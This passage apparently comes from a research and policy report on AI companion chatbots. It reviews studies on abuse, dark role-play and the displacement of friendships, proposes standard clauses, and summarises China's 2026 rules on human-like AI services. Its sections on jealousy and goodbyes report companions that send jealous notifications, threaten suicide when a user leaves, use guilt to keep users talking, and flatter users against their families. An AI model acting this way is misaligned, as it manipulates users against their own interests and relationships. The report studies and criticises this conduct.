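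Users also start much of the harmful content themselves. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) analysed dialogues between users and chatbots with OpenAI's moderation filter, which scores text for sexual content, violence, harassment and self-harm. Almost 27% of the dialogues passed the threshold for extremely harmful content. Some of these may have been erotic scenes that the user wanted, so the figure is a poor measure of wrongdoing. But users usually introduced the harmful content and the chatbots went along with it, which suggests that a developer who removed only the chatbot's unprompted misbehaviour would leave most of these exchanges unchanged.

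### Whether tolerating abuse teaches it

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, the full version of the work Davidson summarised, that a companion can do harm by tolerating abuse. People tend to be harsher online than face to face, and may be harsher still to something they know is not human. Unlike a person, who would object or leave, a companion stays friendly when abused. The user therefore gets practice in speaking harshly without the usual consequences, and may start speaking to people the same way.

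They make a similar argument about subordination. A user can end the relationship at any time, reset the companion to an earlier state or edit its memories. Someone who gets used to this much power might come to expect it over a girlfriend or a colleague, and find it harder to negotiate with them as an equal.

Knox and colleagues present both arguments as hypotheses for others to test. They count a companion as harmful if people are worse off than they would be without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. That comparison could favour a tolerant companion in some cases. A man's wife is better off if he shouts at his chatbot instead of at her, but worse off if shouting at the chatbot makes him more likely to shout at her. Only evidence about what he does afterwards can show which is happening.

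#### Experiments on carry-over

In *How Human is AI?* (2026), Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges told American supervisors to work with ChatGPT on two tasks while praising it, blaming it, expressing anger at it or staying neutral. The supervisors then wrote an email to an invented subordinate who had forgotten a critical step in testing a recently released product. Raters gave the emails an average hostility score of 2.1 after blame and 1.2 after praise. But the researchers do not report that blame led to more hostile emails than a neutral tone did, so the difference may have come from praise making the emails less hostile. The supervisors were also instructed to blame ChatGPT, so they did not choose to do it as someone who abuses a companion does.

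In two experiments by Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), reported in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, people spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but half the participants believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI were more demanding, and afterwards they gave a stranger's caption a slightly lower rating, but they were not significantly less polite to their partner. The experiments show a small change in how people judged others. They do not show that people practised rudeness on the AI and then carried it over to humans.

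Neither study varied how much mistreatment the machine allowed. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) came closest to testing this. It used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. Participants played ten rounds with a programmed partner, which the researchers described as either a bot or a human, and then ten rounds with a real person. Some programmed partners cooperated in every round, even when the participant kept betraying them.

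In the first experiment, people who had played an endlessly cooperative partner had 86% higher odds of cooperating with the next person in a given round than people whose first partner had chosen at random. This is the opposite of what we would expect if tolerance taught people to exploit others. The effect did not differ significantly between bots and supposed humans. It appeared even though participants had increasingly taken advantage of the cooperative bots, compared with supposed humans who behaved identically.

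Two other results are more favourable to Knox and colleagues. Playing any bot roughly halved the odds of cooperating with the next person, compared with playing a supposed human. The best results followed a tit-for-tat partner, which copied the participant's last move and so answered each betrayal with one of its own. Playing this partner tripled the odds of cooperation compared with playing a random one. A companion that sets limits may therefore do more good than one that accepts everything, but the uncertainty ranges for the two strategies overlap. The new partners had also come from the same condition, so some of the effect may reflect two cooperative people encouraging each other. And a game played for points is very different from months of verbal abuse.

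*Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) compared 40 Twitter users who had written to two robots' accounts, some abusively and some not. Those who abused the robots were also more abusive in their other tweets. Abuse may have spread from machines to people, but the result is equally consistent with these users having been abusive all along. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, a review of research on carry-over from machines to people, describes the findings as limited and sometimes indirect.

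#### What a companion should do when a user abuses it

The evidence is too weak to justify requiring companions to punish abuse. Knox and colleagues suggest short timeouts, and a companion that becomes noticeably less engaged until the user makes amends. Timeouts could cut off someone who is swearing because he is desperate. Manipulative partners also withdraw affection until they get an apology, and the tactic would work best on the most attached users.

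A milder recommendation would avoid both problems. The companion could say that it won't continue in that tone and offer to talk about what is wrong. It would never thank the user for an insult or apologise for provoking it. This would be reasonable even if abuse of companions never carried over to people, because it doesn't disadvantage other users. Subordination is harder to limit, since users need the power to delete a companion and its memories to protect their privacy. A developer can at least avoid a default persona that says it enjoys being controlled.

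### The case for dark role-play

Violent and coercive stories are popular. Kieserman and colleagues found violence or abuse in the descriptions of 22% of the most popular Character.AI characters they analysed and 12% of those they chose at random. Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment appeared in 18% of the popular characters' descriptions and 9% of the randomly chosen ones.

Users were more often the targets of the violence than the perpetrators, so these stories raise more concern that people learn to put up with domination than that they practise it. One popular description has a man who slaps the user in a rage, and then suggests that the two love each other all the same. Such a character could make abuse look like a sign of passion.

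Users gave good reasons for wanting dark material. One wrote on Reddit that replaying situations that had triggered past mental health episodes, in a setting where nobody could get hurt, had been an important part of recovery. Others wanted to explore sexual interests privately or to get past writer's block. Some complained of sexual or violent turns they had not asked for, including one who found a coercive scene distressing because it resembled sexual assault. But complaints that the filters were too strict were far more common. Kieserman and colleagues suggest content tags and an option to hide intimate characters, as fan-fiction sites have. They also worry that adults can use child characters to rehearse exploitation "under the guise of fiction".

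#### What fiction excuses

One philosophical account explains why such stories need not mislead anyone. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) starts from Kendall Walton's theory that fiction is a game of make-believe. A novel is a prop that guides what people imagine, like a cup that a child uses as a stethoscope. A viewer can be afraid during a horror film without believing the monster is real, and on this account a user can love or fear a character without believing it is real. One woman compared her chatbot to romance novels, which people read knowing they aren't true.

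A chatbot is an unusual prop in make-believe because it answers. The user and the chatbot make up the story together, and it can include the user's real job, partner and what happened that morning. The story has no set ending, and it appears in a window that looks just like the one the user has for messaging friends. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction and think companies have commercial reasons to design it that way. Their examples include a man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II after his companion chatbot had encouraged the plan.

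They conclude that a company is not excused because a conversation is fictional. They hold people morally responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and taken steps to prevent. A chatbot company has less control over the words than a novelist does, but unlike a novelist it can monitor conversations and update the product after release, as Replika's company did when it cut back erotic role-play. The argument is convincing for patterns that a company can see across many users, but weaker for a single conversation that went wrong unforeseeably. It also gives companies a reason to read more of what their users write.

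### One scene of coercion as fiction, rehearsal and advice

An invented scene illustrates where a standard might set a limit. A man takes his girlfriend's phone, stands in front of the door, and says he will return the phone when she agrees not to go out.

If an adult asks a mafia-boss character to coerce her own character in a story, the companion can play the scene, because no real person is being coerced and she can leave whenever she likes. It should not introduce coercion if she asked only for a romantic dinner, and it has to stop when she wants to stop. That can be hard to tell, because her character may say "let me go" as part of the story. People who role-play such scenes together often agree on a word that always means stop, and an app could do the same. Replika had stop phrases, but its reviewers said they didn't always work.

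A woman whose former boyfriend really did this might want to practise standing up to him. The companion is useful to her only if it plays him convincingly, so a filter that blocked every threat would take away the benefit that the Reddit user described. But a man could use the same scene to practise threatening his girlfriend, giving the character her name and trying one threat after another until the character gives in. The text might be almost identical, but he could then go home and threaten her. The companion should refuse to continue, but it can do so only if it has some sign that the girlfriend exists, such as her name in its memory from earlier conversations.

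Finally, the man asks whether he should take her phone tonight. He is asking for advice, and the companion should tell him not to, even if it has been playing a mafia boss all evening. An in-character reply telling him to lock the door would still be advice, because he means to act on it. The same applies if he pauses a story to ask whether a trick from it would work on his girlfriend.

A clause could therefore state that a companion should not encourage or help a user to coerce a real person, in or out of character, and should end a coercive scene when the user asks. To check compliance, an assessor would write scripts for each version of the scene. The companion should fail if it helps the man, and also if it refuses the story or the woman's rehearsal, because otherwise a company could pass by blocking all dark content.

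The scripts would not detect a man who hides his purpose by changing his girlfriend's name, and no developer could reliably detect him either. The clause also works best for conduct that nearly everyone condemns. If the user were planning to leave his religion or have an affair, an assessor could still distinguish a story from a request for advice, but people would disagree about whether the companion had endorsed anything wrong.

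## Studies of whether companions displace friends and partners

A companion chatbot that never stereotypes anyone or excuses wrongdoing could still leave its user with fewer friends. Researchers have three main hypotheses about how companions affect people's social lives. The displacement hypothesis is that people give a companion time and attention they would otherwise give to other people. The compensation hypothesis is that people who already lack company use companions to make up for it. The rehearsal hypothesis is that people practise with a companion, or sort out their feelings with it, and then get on better with others.

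Companions could displace offline relationships for some people, and serve as rehearsal or compensation for others. Examples are a woman whose companion encourages her to stay in on Fridays (displacement), a shy 15-year-old who uses a companion to practise turning down a date (rehearsal), and a housebound widower who talks to a companion because nobody visits him (compensation).

The hypotheses predict different outcomes when people stop using a companion. If displacement is right, they should start to see other people more. If compensation is right, they should see others about as often as before but feel lonelier. If rehearsal is right, they lose their practice and may gradually see others less.

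Feeling lonely is also different from being alone. In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, their plan for a large French trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) treat the two separately, measuring what they call objective loneliness by counting meals eaten alone and meetings with friends or relatives. A displacement clause is mainly about objective loneliness, because a companion could make someone feel less lonely while she sees fewer people.

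### Why one survey cannot settle the question

Surveys often find that people who chat with AI are lonelier. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes a German survey of nearly 3,300 people in which those who regularly had personal conversations with chatbots often felt lonelier and lived more withdrawn lives. But the French research centre Crédoc found that people who use AI for emotional support have more active social lives than average, though they still feel lonely.

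An invented example shows why neither result establishes what effect the chatbots had. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely and that companions have no effect on loneliness, but 30% of lonely people try one, compared with 10% of everyone else.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a companion | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| Do not use one | 140 | 720 | 16% |

A survey would find that companion users were more than twice as likely to be lonely as non-users, although the companions had not affected anyone's loneliness. A companion that reduced loneliness could also look harmful. If it ended the loneliness of 20 of the 60 lonely users, 29% of users would still be lonely, compared with 16% of non-users.

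The best-known survey of companion users has the same limitation. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, a gap about as large as the one between single people and people in relationships.

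More intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, but not among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use them for companionship, as the compensation hypothesis predicts. The researchers did not ask how much time people spent with others, and they acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause.

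Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, links intense use to poor well-being among people with small social networks. But in the paper, the link between intense use and well-being was positive, and it was stronger in people with smaller networks. Network size made no meaningful difference to the link between companionship use and well-being.

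Some surveys ask users to judge the effect themselves. In McStay's British survey of 1,009 teenage users, two-thirds reported no effect on their friendships and 7% reported that they were withdrawing. This suggests that displacement is not typical, but people are poor judges of gradual change, and a teenager who sees less of his friends may attribute it to exams. Even if only 7% withdraw, that would be 70,000 people in every million users.

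### Following users for a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries repeatedly over 12 months to see whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported feeling more emotionally isolated, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

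This is better evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots than that chatbots make them lonely. Folk and Dunn advise caution because their analyses were exploratory. Something else, such as a divorce, could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) notes that the researchers tracked major life events, which helps, but no list can cover everything that changes in a year.

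Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed Character.AI users twice, about 12 months apart. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent somewhat less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This is consistent with chatbots displacing time with people, but the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether heavier users' time with others had fallen or had always been low. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants took the second survey, and the heaviest users were less likely to do so.

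A clearer result from the same study is that people who used chatbots intensively at the start later used them more for companionship, even after the researchers controlled for how many had first come for companionship. Someone who downloads an app for entertainment can thus come to use it as a companion, so a developer cannot rule out displacement based on why its users signed up.

Evidence that people rehearse social situations with companion chatbots comes mostly from users' own accounts. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), which drew on Reddit posts and 18 interviews, reports that some users did this while others withdrew socially.

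### Trials that gave people a chatbot

Randomised trials avoid the problem in the invented example because chance decides who uses a chatbot. The most favourable results come from short trials. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people talk to a friendly, empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, their loneliness fell significantly, by about as much as it did for people who had talked to another person. The relief recurred when participants had daily conversations for a week. But feeling better after a conversation is compatible with all three hypotheses, and the experiments did not show whether anyone saw their friends more or less.

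*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which first-year university students texted a supportive chatbot, texted a first-year student they did not know, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. The Star reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and about 2% among those who texted the chatbot. Only those who texted another student were reliably less lonely at the end. The chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners and had improved students' moods, so a comforting conversation does not necessarily make people feel more connected.

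*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the trial closest to ordinary companion use, assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. Chatting with Replika did not significantly change participants' social health or relationships overall. People who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with others. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

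This result does not rule out displacement. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would probably miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. A larger trial has since found an effect on loneliness of about 0.1 standard deviations.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The trial compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice, as well as personal, non-personal and open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, so heavier use may not have caused those outcomes.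 Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial could test whether the type of conversation matters but not whether chatbots displace people.

#### The French trial

The largest trial did include a group that carried on as usual. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The 12,365 participants were all French adults, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Fréget and colleagues had planned for about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

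The group that talked to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, and reported more depressive feelings. They also ate more dinners alone, and Osmonbekov reports that they spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant, so a company that relied on satisfaction ratings would have concluded that its product was doing them good.

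This is the best evidence so far that talking to AI can reduce contact with people, but it doesn't show that companions in particular do so. Participants could use any AI tool, and they had personal conversations because the researchers asked them to. Someone who had felt no need to discuss his worries every day might well feel worse for doing so. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that the conversations may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and make people less inclined to go out. A third group that wrote about its worries in a diary would have helped separate the effect of AI from that of dwelling on problems.

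### A trial that took AI away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and participants earned $40 for each week without them.

People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the other participants, by 0.10 standard deviations. This small effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their working hours did not change significantly, so they do not seem to have made time for the extra social contact by working less.

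Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. Eighty-four percent used it most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Some participants said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. An assistant with no persona and no affectionate language can therefore displace people by answering questions that users would otherwise have asked them.

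The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week took part. Before the final survey, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers adjusted for this difference and got similar results. Among those in the two-week group who answered a question about how their social lives had changed, 42% described little or no change.

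How much people gained from stopping did not depend on how long they normally spent with AI each day, but those who had held an account for longer gained more. This counts against relying on a daily time limit to prevent displacement.

AI could also displace people by making them seem worse by comparison. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues whose title says that sycophantic AI "makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time". A friend who forgets a birthday or argues back may seem like harder work to someone who spends every evening with a companion that does neither.

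### Jealousy, guilt and pleas at parting

Some companions compete with people more openly. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. The participants had used general assistants such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek as well as companion apps, and six had ended the relationship.

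One woman's Character.AI companion acted jealous when she mentioned her boyfriend. When she went to visit him, it sent her phone notifications, including "Why are you with a person and not me right now?" She started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" because the companion reacted better to that. Another woman told her companion that she was going to a party, and it told her to change her dress. When she tried to leave it, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her and put her off trying another AI relationship.

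Other pressure was milder. When a student complained to his companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after her exams hesitated because of how it said goodbye. When she logged in again years later for the study, it told her it had missed her.

Companions also made the people around users look less understanding. When one woman's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not realize how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others did not understand. Another participant said that if you described a problem with your boyfriend, the companion would tell you you were right and he was wrong.

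These interviews can't show how common such behaviour is. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their AI relationships, and people with dramatic stories are more likely to post. The companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had written, based on a mentally ill character in a book. Chen and Hiniker call the behaviour a deceptive design pattern that benefits the product, though a language model could also have learned jealous behaviour from romance fiction.

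De Freitas and colleagues studied goodbyes more systematically in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They found that popular companion apps often replied to a goodbye with guilt or a hint about something the user would miss by leaving, and that these replies kept people in the conversation longer. Neither study followed users to see whether this behaviour led them to lose any relationships, so the longer conversations are not evidence that companions displace friends.

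### What a displacement clause could require

No developer can guarantee that its users will keep their friends, so a clause has to require something the developer can control. It could prohibit particular behaviour, call on companies to measure what happens to their users, or recommend that companions encourage contact with people.

#### Prohibiting specified behaviour

A rule could prohibit companions from using guilt, jealousy, threats or claims about their own needs to keep users talking or away from other people. An assessor could test this before release with scripts in which a user says goodbye, mentions a new boyfriend, makes plans with friends or says she is deleting the app. Some of these tests need accounts with a long history, because the companion that objected to the party dress had seemed like a gentleman at first. The assessor would judge only the replies and so would not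 have to prove that the company intended them. Having to prove intent is a difficulty with the IEEE's 2019 wording on manipulation.

The clause should allow a companion to advise someone to keep away from a person when there is a good reason, such as safety. If a woman says that her boyfriend takes her phone and blocks the door, the companion should be free to say that she may be safer without him. It should not give its own loneliness as a reason to avoid someone.

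The same test helps with the friend's birthday dinner. If the companion replies that a quiet evening together sounds lovely, it presents itself as the better option. It could instead say that she sounds worn out and ask whether she would enjoy going for an hour. If she still wants to stay home, it doesn't need to argue.

The companion can also play a jealous character in a story if a user wants one, provided it keeps the jealousy in the story and does not act jealous of her real boyfriend or send her jealous notifications when she visits him in his city.

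The evidence is strong enough to justify firmly prohibiting this behaviour, even without proof that it makes people lose friends. It is wrong for a chatbot to threaten suicide to stop someone leaving, whatever the effect on that person's social life, and developers can prevent it without removing anything of value to users. But the prohibition would prevent only part of the displacement. Contact with people changed in both the French trial and the deactivation trial, and neither change depended on chatbots acting jealous or pleading.

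#### Measuring what happens to users

Companies would have to measure outcomes to detect the rest. They could use the French trial's questions about dinners alone and meetings with friends, which take a minute to answer. A voluntary survey would also avoid the need to read anyone's messages. But asking only current users would repeat the mistake in the invented example, so the company needs a randomised comparison. It could switch off the companion's unprompted messages for a random half of users and ask both groups the same questions three months later. The survey should include people who have stopped using the app, since they may have left because their social lives improved.

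For the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect, such a comparison needs about 16/d² people in each group, where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.10, like the one on loneliness in the deactivation trial, requires about 1,600 people per group, and an effect of 0.06 requires about 4,400. A large company could easily run a comparison of this size, but a start-up with 2,000 users could not, so a clause requiring one should apply only to large companies or let small ones pool their results.

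An average can also hide serious losses. If 7% of users saw friends two fewer times a week and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.14 meetings a week. Companies should therefore report both the average and how many users in each group lost a lot of contact.

The trials support recommending that companies measure and publish how much contact with other people is lost to companion use, but they do not yet support a limit that a product must meet. Nobody has shown how much lost contact a companion typically causes, or how much of it users would regret. A company that had to stay under an arbitrary limit would also have an incentive to choose questions that are poor at detecting lost contact.

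#### Prompts towards human contact

Many people's first idea is for companions to encourage users to see their friends. Zhao and colleagues recommend designing assistants that actively support social interaction, and *Living with AI Companions* suggests letting companions join in conversations with partners, family or friends. Both are reasonable inferences from the studies' results, but neither these studies nor the other trials tested them.

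Prompts to contact other people can easily go wrong. When the woman who later deleted Replika told it that she wanted to go out and talk to people, it encouraged her but added "until then, you always have me". Users may ignore a standard reminder to call a friend, and it could hurt someone who has no friend to call. A more specific suggestion might work better. For example, if a user asks for help with a speech for her sister's wedding, the companion could suggest asking her brother for a story about their childhood. In the deactivation trial, people got some of their extra contact by asking for ordinary help of this kind.

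For now, a standard should recommend that developers try such prompts and measure the results. If it required the prompts, a company could comply by adding a line that users ignore.

### Users who have no other company

One objection to guidance against displacement is that some people would have no company without a companion chatbot, so the guidance would take away their comfort to protect friendships they don't have. Some evidence suggests that chatbots help isolated people. In a New York pilot programme described by Osmonbekov, nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger said that a chatbot would not replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing". ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) cites a South Korean study in which students' loneliness fell by 15% over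 four weeks of regular conversations with a social chatbot. The researchers in the student texting trial thought that isolated people might still benefit from a chatbot.

The Stanford survey is less encouraging. If companions made up for missing friends, the link between companionship use and well-being should have been more positive among people with few confidants than among people with many, but it was not. This was a single survey of people who had chosen to use Character.AI, and it cannot show how they would have felt without it.

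The objection is a good argument against banning companions or limiting everyone's hours. A two-hour limit might free the woman's Friday evenings, but it would leave the housebound widower with nobody to talk to. The objection is a poor argument against prohibiting manipulation, because he loses nothing if his companion never makes him feel guilty for saying goodbye. A trial that reported results separately for isolated people could help his case by showing that they benefit even if the average user does not.

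Having no company may also be temporary. Researchers paired the students with strangers to text, and a university or local charity could do the same at little cost. If a new neighbour invites the widower for coffee, he might feel nervous and tell his companion he would rather stay in. He has no friendship to lose yet, but a companion that says it would miss him could keep him from making one.

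## China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, in force since 15 July 2026, forbid companies from offering services that aim to replace social contact. They also cover discriminatory content, incitement to crime, flattery, users in distress and how a chatbot responds when someone wants to leave. As the measures took effect, the largest platforms closed the features that millions of people had used to build companions.

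### Who issued the measures and which services they cover

The national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), published a draft of the rules on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. It issued the final text on 10 April 2026 jointly with the national planning commission, the industry and public security ministries, and the market regulator (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). A full Japanese translation of the final text by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), allows an article-by-article comparison with the draft.

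The draft covered any AI that simulates human personality, thinking and communication style, and interacts emotionally with people. In February, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that this could cover "just AI companions or virtually all chatbots". The final version narrows the scope to services that offer sustained emotional interaction, including care, companionship and support. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless they involve such interaction.

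A product's label therefore does not decide whether the measures apply. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law in Beijing, told the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that she thinks a work tool would break the rules if it quietly added "emotional memory" and began to act as a companion (冯, 2026, *拟人化互动服务之变*). This approach suits the way people use general assistants, but it leaves companies unsure whether the measures cover their products.

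The measures do not specify how much emotion, or how many conversations, would bring a service within their scope, so it is hard to tell whether they cover the smart speaker used by Chen Xiulan, a retired teacher of 78. She has talked to it every day for two years, and *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) reports that she asks it for information about the weather, her diabetes and the yellowing leaves of her house plant. But she also thanks the speaker and values it as a companion that never gets impatient when she repeats herself.

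### What the measures say about the three concerns

#### Discrimination and stereotypes

The rules give stereotypes the least attention, as do accounts of IEEE 7014.1. Article 8 forbids content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination, stirs up conflict between groups, or insults or defames others. The draft mentioned insults and harm to ethnic unity but not discrimination. Neither version mentions stereotypes or sex discrimination.

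China's older general measures on generative AI, the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, go further. They took effect in August 2023 and still apply to companion chatbots. They require companies to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health when they design algorithms, choose training data, and build and run their models. This covers the stage at which models learn stereotypes. However, a persona can stereotype a group without treating its user any worse, so a regulator would have to interpret "discrimination" broadly to cover it.

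#### Encouraging wrongful conduct

Article 8 also forbids content that incites crime, spreads violence or pornography, or infringes other people's lawful rights. It forbids verbal abuse that harms users' dignity, and emotional manipulation that leads them to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. A companion that told a man to lock his girlfriend in would probably be inciting a crime. The companion that excused a man for reading his partner's messages is a harder case, because he had already read them. A regulator could perhaps argue that the reply infringed the partner's rights or flattered him excessively.

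The article makes no exception for fiction, so a company cannot easily tell whether a mafia romance counts as spreading violence. It also requires companies to respect "social morality and ethics", which is as vague as the word "taboo" in the IEEE's 2017 guidance. When reporters tested companion apps in the spring, one character asked whether the user would be willing to be the other woman if they met in a parallel world. Another, on hearing that the user was in junior high school, replied that it is never too early for romance. The second reply is wrong on almost any ethical view, but the first is harder to judge because it invites the user to imagine an affair, as novels often do.

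#### Dependence and the replacement of social contact

The final rules keep the draft's ban on aiming to replace social contact, with one change. Article 9 of the draft barred companies from making replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence their "design goals". Article 10 of the final text changes this phrase to "service goals", and 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) gives the same wording in Chinese. The new phrase is probably broader, since it could cover how a company advertises and runs a companion as well as how it designs one.

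A company is unlikely to write down that it wants users to lose their friends, so a regulator would have to infer that goal from other evidence, such as the company's records of how it chose between versions of its chatbot.

Article 8 covers excessive catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. English versions connect these parts differently. Latham & Watkins uses "and", while Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* puts "or" before the damage to relationships. If a violation requires every part, the regulator has to show that a companion damaged someone's relationships, which even year-long surveys of users have failed to establish. If any one part is enough, a company could break the rule through excessive catering alone. The draft separately banned services that damage social relationships and didn't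 mention catering or dependence, so the final text is weaker if "and" is the correct reading.

Neither article applies to a work assistant that users never treat as a companion. The measures therefore don't cover tools that displace human contact only because they are convenient. The American trial that took AI away from participants suggests that this kind of displacement happens.

### The duties on companies

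Several duties changed between the draft and the final text, and not always in the same direction.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Measures in force |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | After two hours, a pop-up tells users to take a break | After every two hours, a message or pop-up reminds users to watch the time |
| Emotions and dependence | Companies must assess both | Companies must respond when they find extreme emotions or signs of dependence |
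| Threats of suicide | A person takes over the conversation, and the company alerts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives for anyone under 18; a guardian's consent for other services under 14 |
| Older people | No simulation of their relatives | No such ban; guidance and clear risk warnings |
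| Use of conversations for training | Separate consent needed | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

#### Reminders and leaving a conversation

The two-hour reminder applies to every user. Latham & Watkins and Sixth Tone both describe it as a duty towards users who seem dependent, but Article 18 has no such condition. The rule counts continuous use, so someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes ten times a day would not get a reminder. New York and California also require reminders.

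Users who show signs of dependence must also get a prominent notice that the content comes from AI. This is a weak remedy, since most of them probably already know this and are attached anyway.

Article 19 is more useful. It requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, and bans it from prolonging the interaction to keep the user there. This should rule out the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in popular apps, and an assessor could test for them in an afternoon.

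#### Distress

If a user shows extreme emotion, the companion must respond with calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Under the draft, only minors and older people would be asked to name such a contact when registering, but the final text extends this to users in general.

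#### Minors and older people

The rules for minors became much stricter. Minors can no longer have an AI romantic partner, even if their parents agree, and the measures also ban virtual relatives, such as an AI grandmother. The measures do not mention virtual friends, so a 15-year-old might still be able to practise turning down a date with a character who plays a classmate. Companies must offer a minor mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of their child's use, block characters and limit spending.

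The final rules for older people are looser than the draft. The draft would have barred companies from offering an elderly widow a chatbot that imitated her late husband. The final text permits this if the company displays the risks prominently and responds to her requests for help. Such a chatbot might comfort her, but it would also be an effective way to sell her things.

### Assessment, filing and penalties

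Companies must assess the safety of a companion service when they launch it, add related features or change it substantially through new technology. They must also do so when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, or when it may endanger national security or the public interest. They send the assessment report to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews reports every year and can inspect a company on site. Companies must also register their algorithms under 2022 rules. App stores must check both the assessment and the registration, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

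The assessment covers training data, responses to users in extreme states, complaints, the protection of minors and older people, and users' numbers, ages and hours of use. As Just Security notes, dependence is not a separate category. The draft would have required companies to report how they had implemented most of its articles, including the ban on replacing social contact. Without that requirement, a company could cover every listed topic without reporting whether its users were seeing less of their friends.

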